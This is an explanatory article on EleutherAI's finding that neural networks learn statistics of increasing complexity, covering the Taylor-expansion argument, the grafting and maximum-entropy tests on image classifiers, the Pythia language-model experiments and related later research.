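# EleutherAI's finding that neural networks learn statistics of increasing complexity

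## What it means to learn statistics in order of complexity

During training, a neural network first uses simple statistics of its data, such as averages and pairwise correlations, and only later more complex ones. Belrose, Pope and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and Oregon State University reported evidence for this order in image classifiers and language models. They presented their paper, *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024.

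A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. At each step, the training program runs a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Researchers often save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, which let them later find out what the network relied on after 100 steps or after 10,000.

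The order of learning matters because a large network can fit the same data in many ways. Networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, and researchers have deliberately produced networks that make no errors on their training data but guess at random on everything else, though ordinary training does not produce such networks. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever leads it to some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well, and the order in which a network learns is one place to look for it.

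### Moments and their order

A moment is the average of a product of input coordinates, and its order is the number of factors in the product. The coordinates are usually measured from their means, except at order one, where the result would always be zero. For an image, the coordinates are pixel brightnesses. The average brightness of one pixel is a first-order moment. The covariance of two pixels is a second-order moment. It is the product of each pixel's deviation from its own mean, averaged over all images. Below, "low-order statistics" refers to means and covariances. For text, the counterparts are the frequencies of single tokens (words or pieces of words) and of pairs of tokens.

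Consider images of two pixels, each black (0) or white (1). Class A contains the images (0,0) and (1,1), class B contains (0,1) and (1,0), and both images in a class are equally likely. Each pixel has a mean of 0.5 in both classes, so a classifier that uses only the means can do no better than guess. The covariance between the pixels distinguishes the classes. The product of the two pixels' deviations from 0.5 is always +0.25 in class A, where both pixels lie on the same side of 0.5, and always −0.25 in class B, where they lie on opposite sides.

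The same trick works for third-order statistics. Suppose images have three pixels, and one class contains those with an even number of white pixels while the other contains those with an odd number. The classes have the same means and covariances, and differ only in the product of the three pixels' deviations from their means, which is −0.125 in the even class and +0.125 in the odd class.

### The distributional simplicity bias

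Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) named this learning order the distributional simplicity bias in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, first released as a preprint in 2022. They conjectured that a model trained to classify with SGD "discriminates its inputs using increasingly higher-order input statistics as training progresses". The conjecture concerns which features of the data influence the network, whereas earlier work on simplicity was mostly about how complicated a function the network computes. Their first example shows that the complexity of the function can differ from the complexity of the statistics the network uses.

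The example is a perceptron, a single artificial neuron that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an S-shaped curve. Two classes of points fill two rectangles in a plane, and the remaining input coordinates are noise. Refinetti and colleagues expanded the equation for the weights' motion term by term. At the lowest order, the weights turn towards the difference between the two class means. The next order adds the covariance and turns them towards Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard classifier that multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the within-class covariance. This discounts directions in which the classes are widely spread. The order after that adds nothing. The following one adds the fourth-order cumulant, the part of the fourth moment that means and covariances do not account for, which pushes the weights towards the best possible classifier.

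Simulated training went through these stages in sequence. The set of statistics that determined the direction of the boundary between the classes changed, but the boundary stayed a straight line, so the function never became more complex.

Nobody can solve the equations of a modern deep network this way, so the authors turned to an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They built synthetic "clones" of the collection at several levels of fidelity:

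- a mixture of ten Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions, one per class, with the correct means and covariances and no higher-order structure
- images from ten generative adversarial networks, which also reproduce some higher-order structure
- cifar5m, a set of much more realistic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

The researchers trained the same network from the same starting weights on each clone and on the real photographs, then tested every version on real photographs. For a ResNet18, a common image classifier, the version trained on Gaussian noise patterns matched the version trained on real photographs for about 50 steps. The match lasted about 1,000 steps for the second clone and about 2,000 for cifar5m. The same pattern appeared in a small two-layer network, other convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

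Only the Gaussian clone isolates the effect of a particular order of statistics. No clone can have correct third-order statistics and nothing above them, because a distribution has either no nonzero cumulants above order two or infinitely many. The 1,000 and 2,000 steps therefore reflect overall fidelity to the real data and can't be attributed to order three or four. The starting weights could also affect the result. Independent random weights might favour low-order statistics by themselves, because sums of many independent terms look Gaussian. EleutherAI tested this by starting from a ResNet18 whose weights were already large and strongly correlated from training on ImageNet, a far larger photo collection. It trained faster but learned the statistics in the same order.

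Belrose and colleagues reversed this design. They trained on real data and tested the checkpoints on synthetic data, which in their view gives more direct evidence about how ordinary models generalise. Early in training, image classifiers did well on synthetic images that preserved only low-order statistics, but later they did worse on them. The Pythia language models showed a related pattern on text.

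### The Taylor-expansion argument

The EleutherAI paper also offers a reason to expect the order. A Taylor expansion rewrites a smooth function as a sum of terms built from its derivatives at one point. Fix a network and let L(x) be its loss on an input x. Expand L around the mean input μ, then average over the data. For a single input coordinate the result is

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + L″(μ)/2 · E[(x − μ)²] + L‴(μ)/6 · E[(x − μ)³] + L⁗(μ)/24 · E[(x − μ)⁴] + …

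where E denotes the average. The first-order term has dropped out because deviations from the mean average to zero. Every remaining term is a derivative of the loss times a moment of the data, divided by a factorial. With many coordinates the formula has the same shape and includes the mixed moments, such as covariances. If the first few terms add up to nearly the whole loss, the network's average performance depends on low-order statistics and hardly on anything else.

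For example, suppose the loss is eˣ and x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean μ is 0.5. Every derivative of eˣ at 0.5 is about 1.6487.

| Order | Derivative ÷ factorial | Moment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6487 | 1 | 1.6487 |
| 2 | 0.8244 | 0.25 | 0.2061 |
| 3 | 0.2748 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0687 | 0.0625 | 0.0043 |

The sum is 1.8591, which matches the exact average, (1 + e)/2, to four decimal places. Someone who knew only the mean and variance of x would predict 1.8548, which is about a quarter of one per cent too low.

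In an untrained network whose inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the higher-order terms fall off very quickly, provided the network's derivatives are well behaved. A product of such inputs tends to shrink as factors are added, and if the coordinates are independent, it shrinks exponentially with the order. This roughly cancels the exponential growth in the number of distinct moments, so the factorials in the denominators make the higher-order terms shrink quickly. As training proceeds, the derivatives become correlated with the corresponding moments, and the higher-order terms can grow. Belrose and colleagues find it natural to suppose that they grow in order, the second before the third and so on. They add in a footnote that the low-order terms account for far more of the loss at the start, so gradient descent plausibly changes them first.

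*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* presents this argument under the heading "Intuition", and it isn't rigorous enough for a stronger label. The expansion requires a smooth loss, but many networks use the ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, and so has a kink at zero. The paper's answer is that smooth functions can approximate ReLU as closely as one likes. This is true of ReLU's values, but the closer a smooth curve follows the kink, the larger its second derivative there, and the argument needs derivatives that don't grow too large.

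Independence is a worse fit. If pixels were independent, any moment containing some pixel only once would be exactly zero when measured from the means, and most terms in the sum would vanish. But Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, a philosophical study of why networks generalise, stress that the pixels of one object are highly correlated and that image collections are full of higher-order structure. The argument also contains a slip, because the formula uses moments measured from the mean, while the claim that moments shrink steadily with order is about moments measured from zero. In the toy case, the moments of order two, three and four measured from the mean are 0.25, 0 and 0.0625, which do not decline steadily. The slip is easy to repair, since deviations from the mean are also smaller than one in size.

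The larger gap is that the formula describes a network at one moment, not how its weights change. It therefore doesn't explain why the higher terms, which start small, would grow in order, and that was the claim that needed explaining. Refinetti and colleagues had considered an expansion in the weights, which does describe change during training. Near its starting point, a model is roughly linear in its weights, then quadratic, and so on. This explains the perceptron's behavior. In deep networks that learn their own features, however, the approximation fails early in training, yet the networks trained on cifar5m and on real photographs kept behaving alike for much longer.

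### Later theory of why the order arises

The most direct explanation so far comes from Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*. They first showed the bias in a new setting, using a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. For about the first 1,000 training steps, the model did equally well on CIFAR-10 photographs and on Gaussian samples with the same means and covariances. They then studied a case simple enough to solve, in which the data look like plain Gaussian noise in every direction except two. One direction has a larger variance, so it can be detected from the covariance. The other has ordinary variance but a non-Gaussian distribution, which can be detected only from fourth-order statistics.

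A single-neuron denoiser has to turn its weight vector towards these directions. In a space of d dimensions, a random starting vector is nearly perpendicular to both, with an overlap of about 1/√d. If a direction first appears in statistics of order k, the pull towards it is proportional to the overlap raised to the power k − 1. With 100 dimensions the overlap starts near 0.1, so, ignoring constants, the pull is 0.1 towards the covariance direction and 0.001 towards the fourth-order one. Bardone and colleagues proved that learning the covariance direction takes a number of samples roughly proportional to d, while learning the fourth-order direction takes at least on the order of d³.

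The delay is not inevitable. When the hidden variables behind the two directions are positively correlated, the denoiser can find both in roughly linear time, because the covariance then contains some information about the second direction. The authors also say that their theory cannot fully account for how soon the real diffusion model departed from the Gaussian samples, which they attribute to the idealised setting, with its isolated higher-order signal. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) reports a compatible result for simple image classifiers. They learn first from the amplitudes of the wave patterns that make up an image, which correspond to lower-order statistics, and then from the phases, which correspond to higher-order ones.

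Another line of work tries to predict the order from measurements of the data. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, studied kernel regression, a simpler method that behaves like certain extremely wide networks. They split the function to be learned into polynomials of the input and gave each one a priority equal to the product of the data's variances along the directions it involves, times a coefficient that depends on its degree. Small networks trained on a dataset resembling CIFAR-10 learned the polynomials in the predicted order. Under this formula, high-degree polynomials usually come late, but a squared term in a high-variance direction can come before a linear term in a low-variance one. The prediction works best when the data are high-dimensional and "Gaussian enough". It concerns polynomials in the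 target function, which are different from moments of the inputs.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why learning often happens in steps. A saddle is a point where the loss surface is flat but lower points lie nearby. A network that starts from small weights can move from one saddle to the next. At each saddle, it computes something that a smaller network could have computed, and each time it leaves one, it begins to use one or a few more units. In linear networks, the weights grow exponentially at a rate set by the strength of each input-output correlation, so the network learns the strongest correlation first.

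The theory uses "simple" to mean "needs few units" and does not rank moments by order. It also has known exceptions, since large random starting weights generally remove the steps and networks with the tanh activation probably lack them. Zhang and colleagues analysed the dynamics only for two-layer networks. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, have results on the first escape in deeper networks, but according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), describing the whole course of training in those networks remains an open problem. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic about the field but find no unified framework for nonlinear networks.

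The order of a statistic may not be what determines when a network learns it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position* that networks may simply favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that nature, or the way people collect data, makes such patterns easy to express in low-order statistics. This is hard to rule out for photographs and text. But it cannot fully explain the solvable denoiser, where both hidden directions are present in every training example and the network still finds one far sooner.

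## The tests on image classifiers

To test for this order, Belrose and colleagues first had to define what it means for a network to "use" statistics up to some order. Their idea is that changing those statistics should strongly affect the network's answers, while changing the higher-order ones should hardly matter. They turned this into two criteria:

- **Grafting.** Giving images of class A the low-order statistics of class B should make the network classify them as B.
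- **Deletion.** Removing the information in the higher-order statistics should not hurt the network's performance.

Refinetti and colleagues compared separately trained networks, whereas these tests apply to successive checkpoints of one network trained on real images. The network should pass both tests at order two while it relies only on means and covariances, and start to fail them as it comes to rely on anything more.

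### Grafting with optimal transport

A grafting edit has to change the low-order statistics and as little else as possible, or a change in the classifier's answer could have many causes. The researchers made three kinds of edit using optimal transport, a way to turn samples of one distribution into samples of another while changing each as little as possible.

The bounded mean shift changes only a pixel's average brightness, moving it from the class A average to the class B average. Adding the same amount to that pixel in every image would do this, but it could push bright values past the maximum of 1. The algorithm therefore caps those values at 1 and spreads the rest of the change over the other images. Suppose a pixel has the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in three images, and its mean has to rise to 0.7. Adding 0.167 to each would take the brightest value to 1.067, so the algorithm sets that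 value to 1 and raises the others by 0.2, to 0.4 and 0.7.

Coordinatewise quantile normalization matches the full distribution of each pixel's values. If a pixel is brighter than it is in 90% of class A's images, the edit gives it the value that is brighter than 90% of class B's. In symbols, x becomes F_B⁻¹(F_A(x)), where F(x) is the share of a class's images in which the pixel is no brighter than x. The paper shows a photograph of a Pekinese dog edited to match goldfish pictures. The grass is slightly darker and the fur reddish, but the image still plainly shows a dog, because the correlations between pixels are largely intact. The edit also changes each pixel's variance, a second-order moment, but the paper still classes it as a first-order method. This is reasonable because a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), which have about 4.7 million distinct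 second-order moments, and only 3,072 of those are variances.

Gaussian optimal transport changes all the means and covariances at once:

T(x) = A(x − m_P) + m_Q, with A = Σ_P^(−1/2) (Σ_P^(1/2) Σ_Q Σ_P^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_P^(−1/2)

Here x is the image written as a list of numbers, m_P and Σ_P are the mean and covariance matrix of the original class, and m_Q and Σ_Q are those of the target class. For a single pixel, A is the target's standard deviation divided by the original's. If the pixel has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the original class, and 0.6 and 0.2 in the target class, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.6 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, which is still one standard deviation above the mean. Despite its name, the method also works on data that are not Gaussian, and no other edit that produces the target's mean and covariance moves the images less in squared distance.

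The edit also changes higher-order statistics. In the one-pixel example, every deviation from the mean doubles, so the third-order moment grows eightfold. The formula can also produce values outside the valid range, and would turn 0.65 into 1.1. A network that classifies the edited image as B could therefore, in principle, be responding to something other than means and covariances. This is one reason the deletion test is also useful.

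### Deletion with maximum-entropy images

For the deletion test, the researchers generated maximum-entropy data, which are synthetic images that match chosen statistics of a class and are otherwise as random as possible. Their simplest method draws each pixel independently from the values it takes in that class, which preserves each pixel's distribution but removes any relation between pixels. A stricter version keeps only each pixel's mean and draws values between 0 and 1 from an exponential distribution with that mean.

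At second order, the maximum-entropy distribution is a Gaussian with the class's mean and covariance. But Gaussian samples contain impossible pixel values, and a network might quickly learn the valid range and then do badly on the samples for that reason alone. The researchers knew of no formula for the maximum-entropy distribution restricted to valid values, so they built the images by optimisation. They started from Gaussian samples, clipped them to the valid range, and adjusted the pixels until the batch matched the desired mean and covariance. The optimisation also gave a small reward for distance between neighbouring images, to keep the batch as varied as possible. Making about 200,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels took 65 seconds on one graphics processor and cost about two cents.

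For images of that size, the full table of third-order statistics has 12,288³ entries and would take up nearly eight terabytes. The researchers worked through it in slices, which took 36 hours, but the samples never matched the statistics closely enough. Even for the smaller CIFAR-10 images, they were adjusting about three million pixel values to match 29 billion entries, many of them duplicates.

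### Data and networks

The tests used five image collections: CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST (clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFARNet, which was built for the study. CIFARNet contains 200,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels from ImageNet-21K, with 20,000 in each of ten broad classes that roughly match those of CIFAR-10. The classes are this large because a covariance matrix at this resolution has about 150 million entries, and a good estimate needs plenty of data. No images were larger than this; doubling the side of an image multiplies the computation for Gaussian optimal transport by 64.

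The main networks were ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network, and Swin Transformer V2, each in five sizes. They trained for 65,536 steps on batches of 128 images, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, rose gradually over the first 2,000 steps. To check these choices, the researchers trained a third network, RegNet-Y, with a different optimiser and without the gradual rise in learning rate. They averaged every curve over three random seeds.

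### The rise and fall of sensitivity

The researchers counted a prediction on a grafted image as correct if the network chose the target class. Random guessing among ten classes would score 10%, and a network that ignored the edit would score far lower because it would keep choosing the original class. On CIFAR-10, every model scored well above 10% for part of its training. ConvNeXt passed 40% after about 1,024 steps on images with second-order edits. For quantile-normalized images, the effect lasted from roughly step 16 to step 4,096 and peaked at about step 512.

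At a score of 40%, the graft failed on most images, but a network this early in training also misclassifies many unedited photographs. The peak falls within the 2,000 steps when the learning rate was rising, which may have lengthened the early phase. The gradual increase can't have produced the pattern by itself, since the pattern also appeared in RegNet-Y, which was trained without one.

The maximum-entropy images gave the clearest evidence that networks learn simpler statistics first. Accuracy on first-order samples peaked earlier and at a lower level than accuracy on second-order samples. Networks did better on second-order samples whose pixel values stayed in the valid range, so the concern about impossible values was justified. On some collections, networks early in training even did better on the independent-pixel images than on real ones. This is probably because real photographs,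 unlike the independent-pixel images, vary in ways that affect many pixels together, such as lighting, and this variation can hide the average picture of a class.

SVHN was the exception, as no model beat chance on its first-order synthetic images. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the colours, fonts and backgrounds of house numbers vary so much that averages carry little information about the digit. A white 3 on black and a black 3 on white average to plain grey, much as the two classes of two-pixel images in the earlier example had identical means. ConvNeXt and Swin also needed a lower learning rate on SVHN, so the timing of the SVHN curves isn't directly comparable with the other datasets.

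Later in training, accuracy on the synthetic images fell, often to below chance, and the loss followed a U-shaped curve. This is easy to understand for grafted images, because a mature network recognises the dog and ignores its goldfish colours. The fall on maximum-entropy images is harder to interpret. The network may have stopped using means and covariances, or it may still use them, but only in combination with edges and textures that these images lack. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities, so "less sensitive to low-order statistics" describes the network's behaviour on synthetic images and doesn't imply that it has discarded what it learned.

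MNIST and Fashion MNIST showed little decline, probably because means and covariances describe such simple pictures well. The synthetic MNIST digits are recognisable, while the synthetic CIFAR-10 images look nothing like their classes. Results on CIFARNet were similar to those on CIFAR-10, but with somewhat lower peaks on second-order samples, which may mean that networks learn higher-order statistics sooner when images have more pixels. The size of the network made very little difference.

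### What the two criteria can establish

Together, the tests are good evidence that means and covariances drive a classifier's answers early in training. Grafting shows that changing these statistics changes the answer on otherwise realistic images, and deletion shows that they are enough for better-than-chance accuracy when no further structure is present. Neither test reveals what the network computes internally. The tests also can't separate the effect of a statistic's order from that of the pattern's frequency, the alternative explanation Biderman and colleagues raise.

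Later experiments have found the same order by other means. In one experiment from *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt trained a small network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, and tested it on images whose phases they had swapped between the two classes. Early in training the swap did not affect the network's performance, but later it did. *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* (2026) reports the same order in a two-layer network that learned to distinguish generated images resembling Fashion MNIST from pure noise.

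The later decline may be less general. When Bardone and colleagues tested their image-denoising model, its performance on Gaussian samples levelled off while that on real photographs kept improving. They found the same sequence of learning on CelebA, a dataset of faces.

The stages also depend on each other, which the two criteria would miss. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* also describes networks trained on images in which only the phases distinguished the classes. The networks started learning late when every wave pattern had the same strength. They started considerably sooner when both classes shared a natural mix of strengths, in which coarse patterns dominate, although the mix contained no information about the class. The effect also appeared in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 images. Pairwise statistics can therefore help a network find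 higher-order ones even when the pairwise statistics don't distinguish the classes.

In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025), Quirke and Belrose, who both co-wrote the original paper, removed the low-order differences between classes from the training data. One method gave all classes the same mean. Another used Gaussian optimal transport to give them the same covariance as well, and a third did approximately the same by adjusting the images directly. The scores below are areas under the learning curve on CIFAR-10 with normalised pixel values, so a higher score means slower learning.

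| Network | Unedited | Equal means | Equal means and covariances (transport) | Equal means and covariances (direct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward network | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 | 10.02 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 | 8.71 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 | 5.37 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 | 9.29 |

Every network learned more slowly when the classes had equal means, although the difference for ConvNeXt was about as small as the variation between runs. This fits the idea that differences between the means normally help networks learn early in training, but it also shows that networks can learn without them.

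ConvNeXt's 1.67 is the odd result. On transport-edited data, ConvNeXt and Swin learned slowly for about 16 passes, then their loss dropped sharply and ended lower than on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this "backfiring". The editing method applies a different linear map to each class. Valid pixel values fill a cube, and each map turns that cube into a differently slanted box, so a capable network can learn to recognise the class from the shape of the box.

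The grafting test uses maps of the same kind but avoids this flaw, because it uses synthetic data only for testing. Its classifiers trained only on real images, so they never had a chance to learn which box goes with which class.

Whether the order continues past the second step is still unsettled for images. The third-order samples could have tested this if they had fully matched their target statistics, because they would then have contained no more higher-order structure than the third-order statistics force on them. They matched only partially, but still improved accuracy over second-order samples in 10 of 15 combinations of network and image collection. The exceptions were all three networks on SVHN, and RegNet-Y on CIFAR-10 and CIFARNet. The authors "place little weight" on these results because the samples missed their targets. The later experiments with swapped phases, denoisers and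 equalised classes compare second-order statistics with everything above them, so they don't test whether networks learn third-order statistics before fourth-order ones.

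## The tests on the Pythia language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Tokens, unlike pixels, have no brightness to average, so Belrose and colleagues first had to define moments for text. They then tested the learning order on Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, or weights, that EleutherAI built for research on training. All the models learned from the Pile, a large and varied text collection, over 143,000 steps of about two million tokens each. EleutherAI published checkpoints from throughout training and spaced them most closely in the first steps, when the simplest statistics should matter most.

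### Why token frequencies are moments

An n-gram is a group of n tokens, and its frequency is how often those tokens occur together. A single token is a unigram and a pair is a bigram. To turn these frequencies into moments, the researchers used one-hot encoding, which replaces each token with a row of zeros and a single 1 whose position identifies the token. If the vocabulary contains only "apple" and "pear", then "apple" becomes (1,0), "pear" becomes (0,1), and "apple apple pear" becomes (1,0,1,0,0,1).

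The second number is 1 only if the first token is "pear", and the fifth is 1 only if the third token is "apple", so their product is 1 when both are true and 0 otherwise. The average of this product over many texts is the probability of finding "pear" in first place and "apple" in third. It is both a second-order moment and a bigram frequency. Similarly, a longer product is 1 only when all its factors are 1, so its average is the probability that all the corresponding tokens appear in their places. Raising a factor to a higher power changes nothing, because 0² is 0 and 1² is 1. Belrose and colleagues' first theorem generalises this by showing that every moment of one-hot encoded text is an n-gram frequency, and vice versa.

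These moments are measured from zero, but they are easy to convert to moments measured from the mean. The covariance of two of the numbers is the frequency of the pair minus the product of the two single-token frequencies.

A language model doesn't compute with one-hot rows directly. It first turns each token into an embedding, a shorter list of numbers that it learns during training. The second theorem covers this step. Suppose the embedding is a single number, 2 for "apple" and 5 for "pear". The average product of the embeddings in first and third place is then

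4·P(apple, apple) + 10·P(apple, pear) + 10·P(pear, apple) + 25·P(pear, pear)

where P is the probability of finding those two tokens in those places. Anyone who knows the bigram frequencies can calculate it. In general, if two collections of text have the same n-gram frequencies up to some order, their embeddings have the same moments up to that order. The reverse can fail, because embeddings can hide differences. If three tokens have the embeddings 1, 2 and 3, a text that contains only the middle token has the same mean as one split evenly between the other two.

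Two collections of text can differ only in their third-order statistics, like the three-pixel images in the earlier example. One collection might contain all eight three-letter strings of a and b, and the other only aaa, abb, bab and bba, with the strings in each collection equally likely.

| Frequency | All eight strings | Only aaa, abb, bab, bba |
|---|---|---|
| Any one letter in any one place | 1/2 | 1/2 |
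| Any two letters in any two places | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| aaa | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| aab | 1/8 | 0 |

A learner limited to second-order statistics cannot tell these collections apart, but the second one follows a simple rule that every string has an even number of b's. Someone who knows this rule can always predict the third letter from the first two, while someone who knows only the pair frequencies has to guess. A pattern can therefore be simple to describe without showing up in the low-order statistics.

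### Scoring Pythia on random text

Only the deletion test carried over from image classifiers to text, because grafting requires classes and the Pile has none. The researchers counted the tokens and adjacent pairs in the whole Pile and used the counts to generate maximum-entropy text. They drew each token independently according to its frequency for unigram text, and according to how often it follows the previous token for bigram text. They also generated 3-gram and 4-gram text using counts from a subset of the Pile. They then measured how well each Pythia checkpoint predicted 4,096 sequences of each kind, each 2,049 tokens long.

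The loss is measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of the text using the model's predictions. No predictor can achieve an average loss below the entropy of the text, which is 2.89 bits per byte for unigram text and 2.04 for bigram text. Bigram text is more predictable because each token depends on the one before.

On both unigram and bigram text, the loss fell steeply to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024 and then fell again. It reached the low point earlier on unigram text than on bigram text, the same order as in the image classifiers. The low point was also higher on unigram text, but this is little evidence about learning, because the lowest possible loss is also higher on unigram text.

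These low points come so early that the gradual rise in the learning rate at the start of training might have produced them. To test this, the researchers retrained the two smallest models they examined, with 14 million and 70 million parameters, and stretched the rise over 14,300 steps. This had no consistent effect on the shape of the curves. Repeated runs of four of the smaller models with different random seeds also gave very similar results.

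The early fall on bigram text doesn't by itself show that the models had learned anything about pairs, because knowing which tokens are common already helps. Chang and Bergen met this problem in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021). As their models' predictions approached the unigram frequencies, they also moved closer to those of a bigram model, mostly because of the unigram learning. They came closest to the bigram model's predictions later, then moved away from those too. The better evidence in the Pythia experiment is therefore that the low point for bigram text came later than the one for unigram text.

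In the theorem, the tokens of an n-gram can be anywhere in the text, so second-order statistics include how often "the" occurs two places before "dog". Belrose and colleagues left out such non-adjacent pairs because they would have needed far too much memory and storage. Their bigram text preserved only the frequencies of adjacent pairs, whereas their second-order images preserved the covariance of every pair of pixels. The results therefore cannot show when Pythia learned that a verb tends to agree with a noun several tokens earlier.

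The loss never rose on 3-gram or 4-gram text. On 3-gram text it levelled off at about the time it was rising on 1-gram and 2-gram text. The researchers think this levelling off may be a weaker form of the same effect.

In text, it is also harder to separate the order of a statistic from its frequency, because a pair of tokens can never be more common than either token alone. If networks learn common patterns first, as Biderman and colleagues suggested, they would tend to learn unigrams before bigrams anyway.

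### The second fall in loss

The image classifiers got worse on synthetic images and mostly stayed worse, so Pythia's second improvement needs another explanation. Belrose and colleagues propose in-context learning, a language model's ability to use the earlier part of a text to better predict the later part. After a few hundred tokens of random text, a model with this ability could stop predicting grammatical sentences and instead predict tokens according to their frequencies.

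If the model adjusts to unigram and bigram text within a sequence, its loss should fall from the beginning of the sequence to the end. The researchers checked this in the largest model, Pythia-12B, at six checkpoints. Early in training, the loss was the same at every position. At later checkpoints, it rose over the first few tokens and then slowly declined. The initial rise makes sense because the first token of unigram text looks like the first token of any text, and bigram text looks normal for two tokens. The model starts by making the predictions it would make for ordinary text, and does badly until it adjusts.

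The researchers rightly call this evidence "correlational" in the results section, but in the conclusion they describe the improvement as "driven by" in-context learning. They observed two changes at roughly the same time in one model, and didn't disable in-context learning to see whether the second fall would disappear.

In-context learning also fits the timing of the loss changes better for unigram text than for bigram text. On unigram text, some in-context learning was visible by step 1,000, just before the loss changed direction. On bigram text, it appeared only after step 8,000, although the loss had been falling since about step 1,024. Six checkpoints are too few to date the change precisely, but in-context learning probably doesn't fully explain the falling loss on bigram text.

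### The same order on ordinary text

Unlike random text, real sentences give a model more than frequencies to go on. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) studied predictions on real sentences in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They examined 1,418 checkpoints from models including Pythia models of all sizes, GPT-2 models and two designs that are not transformers, Mamba and RWKV. For words in sentences that were not in the training data, they compared the probability each model assigned with the probability from n-gram counts, for n from one to five.

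The correlation with unigram probabilities peaked first, then the correlation with bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. This is close to a test of the same claim, and it extends the order well beyond pairs, although only for adjacent words.

Because n-gram probabilities of different lengths are correlated, the researchers also fitted a regression that separated the contributions of unigram probability, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the preceding words. The unigram contribution rose first, while the 5-gram contribution stayed near or slightly below zero. Then the unigram contribution fell and the 5-gram contribution rose. When the unigram contribution peaked, the three predictors together explained between 86 and 98 per cent of the variation in the models' log-probabilities.

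All the designs went through these phases, so Michaelov and colleagues suggested that the task of predicting the next word may matter more than the type of network. If so, we would learn at least as much about text as about neural networks from the order of the phases.

### Do small models forget?

The smaller Pythia models' loss on random text started to rise again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that this is a form of "catastrophic forgetting". They suggest that all the models learn simple n-gram statistics early, and that more sophisticated features later crowd these out in the smaller models, while larger models have enough capacity to keep both. The larger models' loss on unigram text may also have risen slightly, but by too little for the experiment to measure reliably.

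Michaelov and colleagues found that, on real sentences, larger models moved further from unigram and bigram predictions than smaller ones did. This is compatible with EleutherAI's finding, although it looks like the opposite. Real sentences contain better clues than word frequency, and a large model can use those clues without losing its knowledge of frequencies.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, found that Pythia-410M's predictions came closest to unigram frequencies at training step 256, and Pythia-1B's at step 128, before moving away. This matches the early low point in EleutherAI's experiment. After the predictions moved away, the researchers could still read the frequencies from the models' internal activity with a probe, a simple linear model trained for that purpose. *The Direction of Ignorance*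 (2026) reports that fully trained Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models all encode unigram frequencies along a single internal direction, which formed within a few thousand steps in Pythia.

So a model's predictions can move away from simple statistics while it retains the information. It is unclear whether this holds for the smallest Pythia models, since Wang and colleagues studied only the two mid-sized ones. A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. Even so, "forgetting" is at best a guess about the cause of the late rise, because a model that had only stopped relying on frequencies in random text would produce the same curve.

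### Groups of more than two tokens

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) ran the most ambitious test of higher orders in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*. They built "clones" of a text collection in which only a limited number of tokens can interact at once. Three tokens interact when they depend on each other in a way that their pairwise relations can't explain, as in the even-number-of-b's rule. In theory, text with interactions among at most m tokens is the maximum-entropy text that matches the frequencies of all groups of up to m tokens, adjacent or not. A perfect clone would therefore also match the frequencies of the gapped groups missing from the Pythia experiment.

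To make the clones, the researchers trained special transformers to fill in missing tokens. With one layer, the prediction is based on a weighted sum of the other tokens, so it captures only pairs. Each additional layer squares the output of the one before, which doubles the number of tokens that can be multiplied together. Counting the missing token itself, n layers can capture interactions among up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 tokens. Two, four and six layers thus give limits of 3, 9 and 33. (An appendix gives the limit as n + 1, but that doesn't fit the derivation.)

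The researchers then trained an ordinary four-layer transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written children's stories, and tested it on the clones during training. Its losses on all the clones fell together until about step 6,000. Its loss on the 3-token clone barely changed after step 10,000, and its loss on the 9-token clone levelled off after about step 30,000. Its loss on the 33-token clone was still falling at step 100,000. A small model trained, like Pythia, to predict the next token showed the same pattern, and so did a transformer trained on Wikipedia articles.

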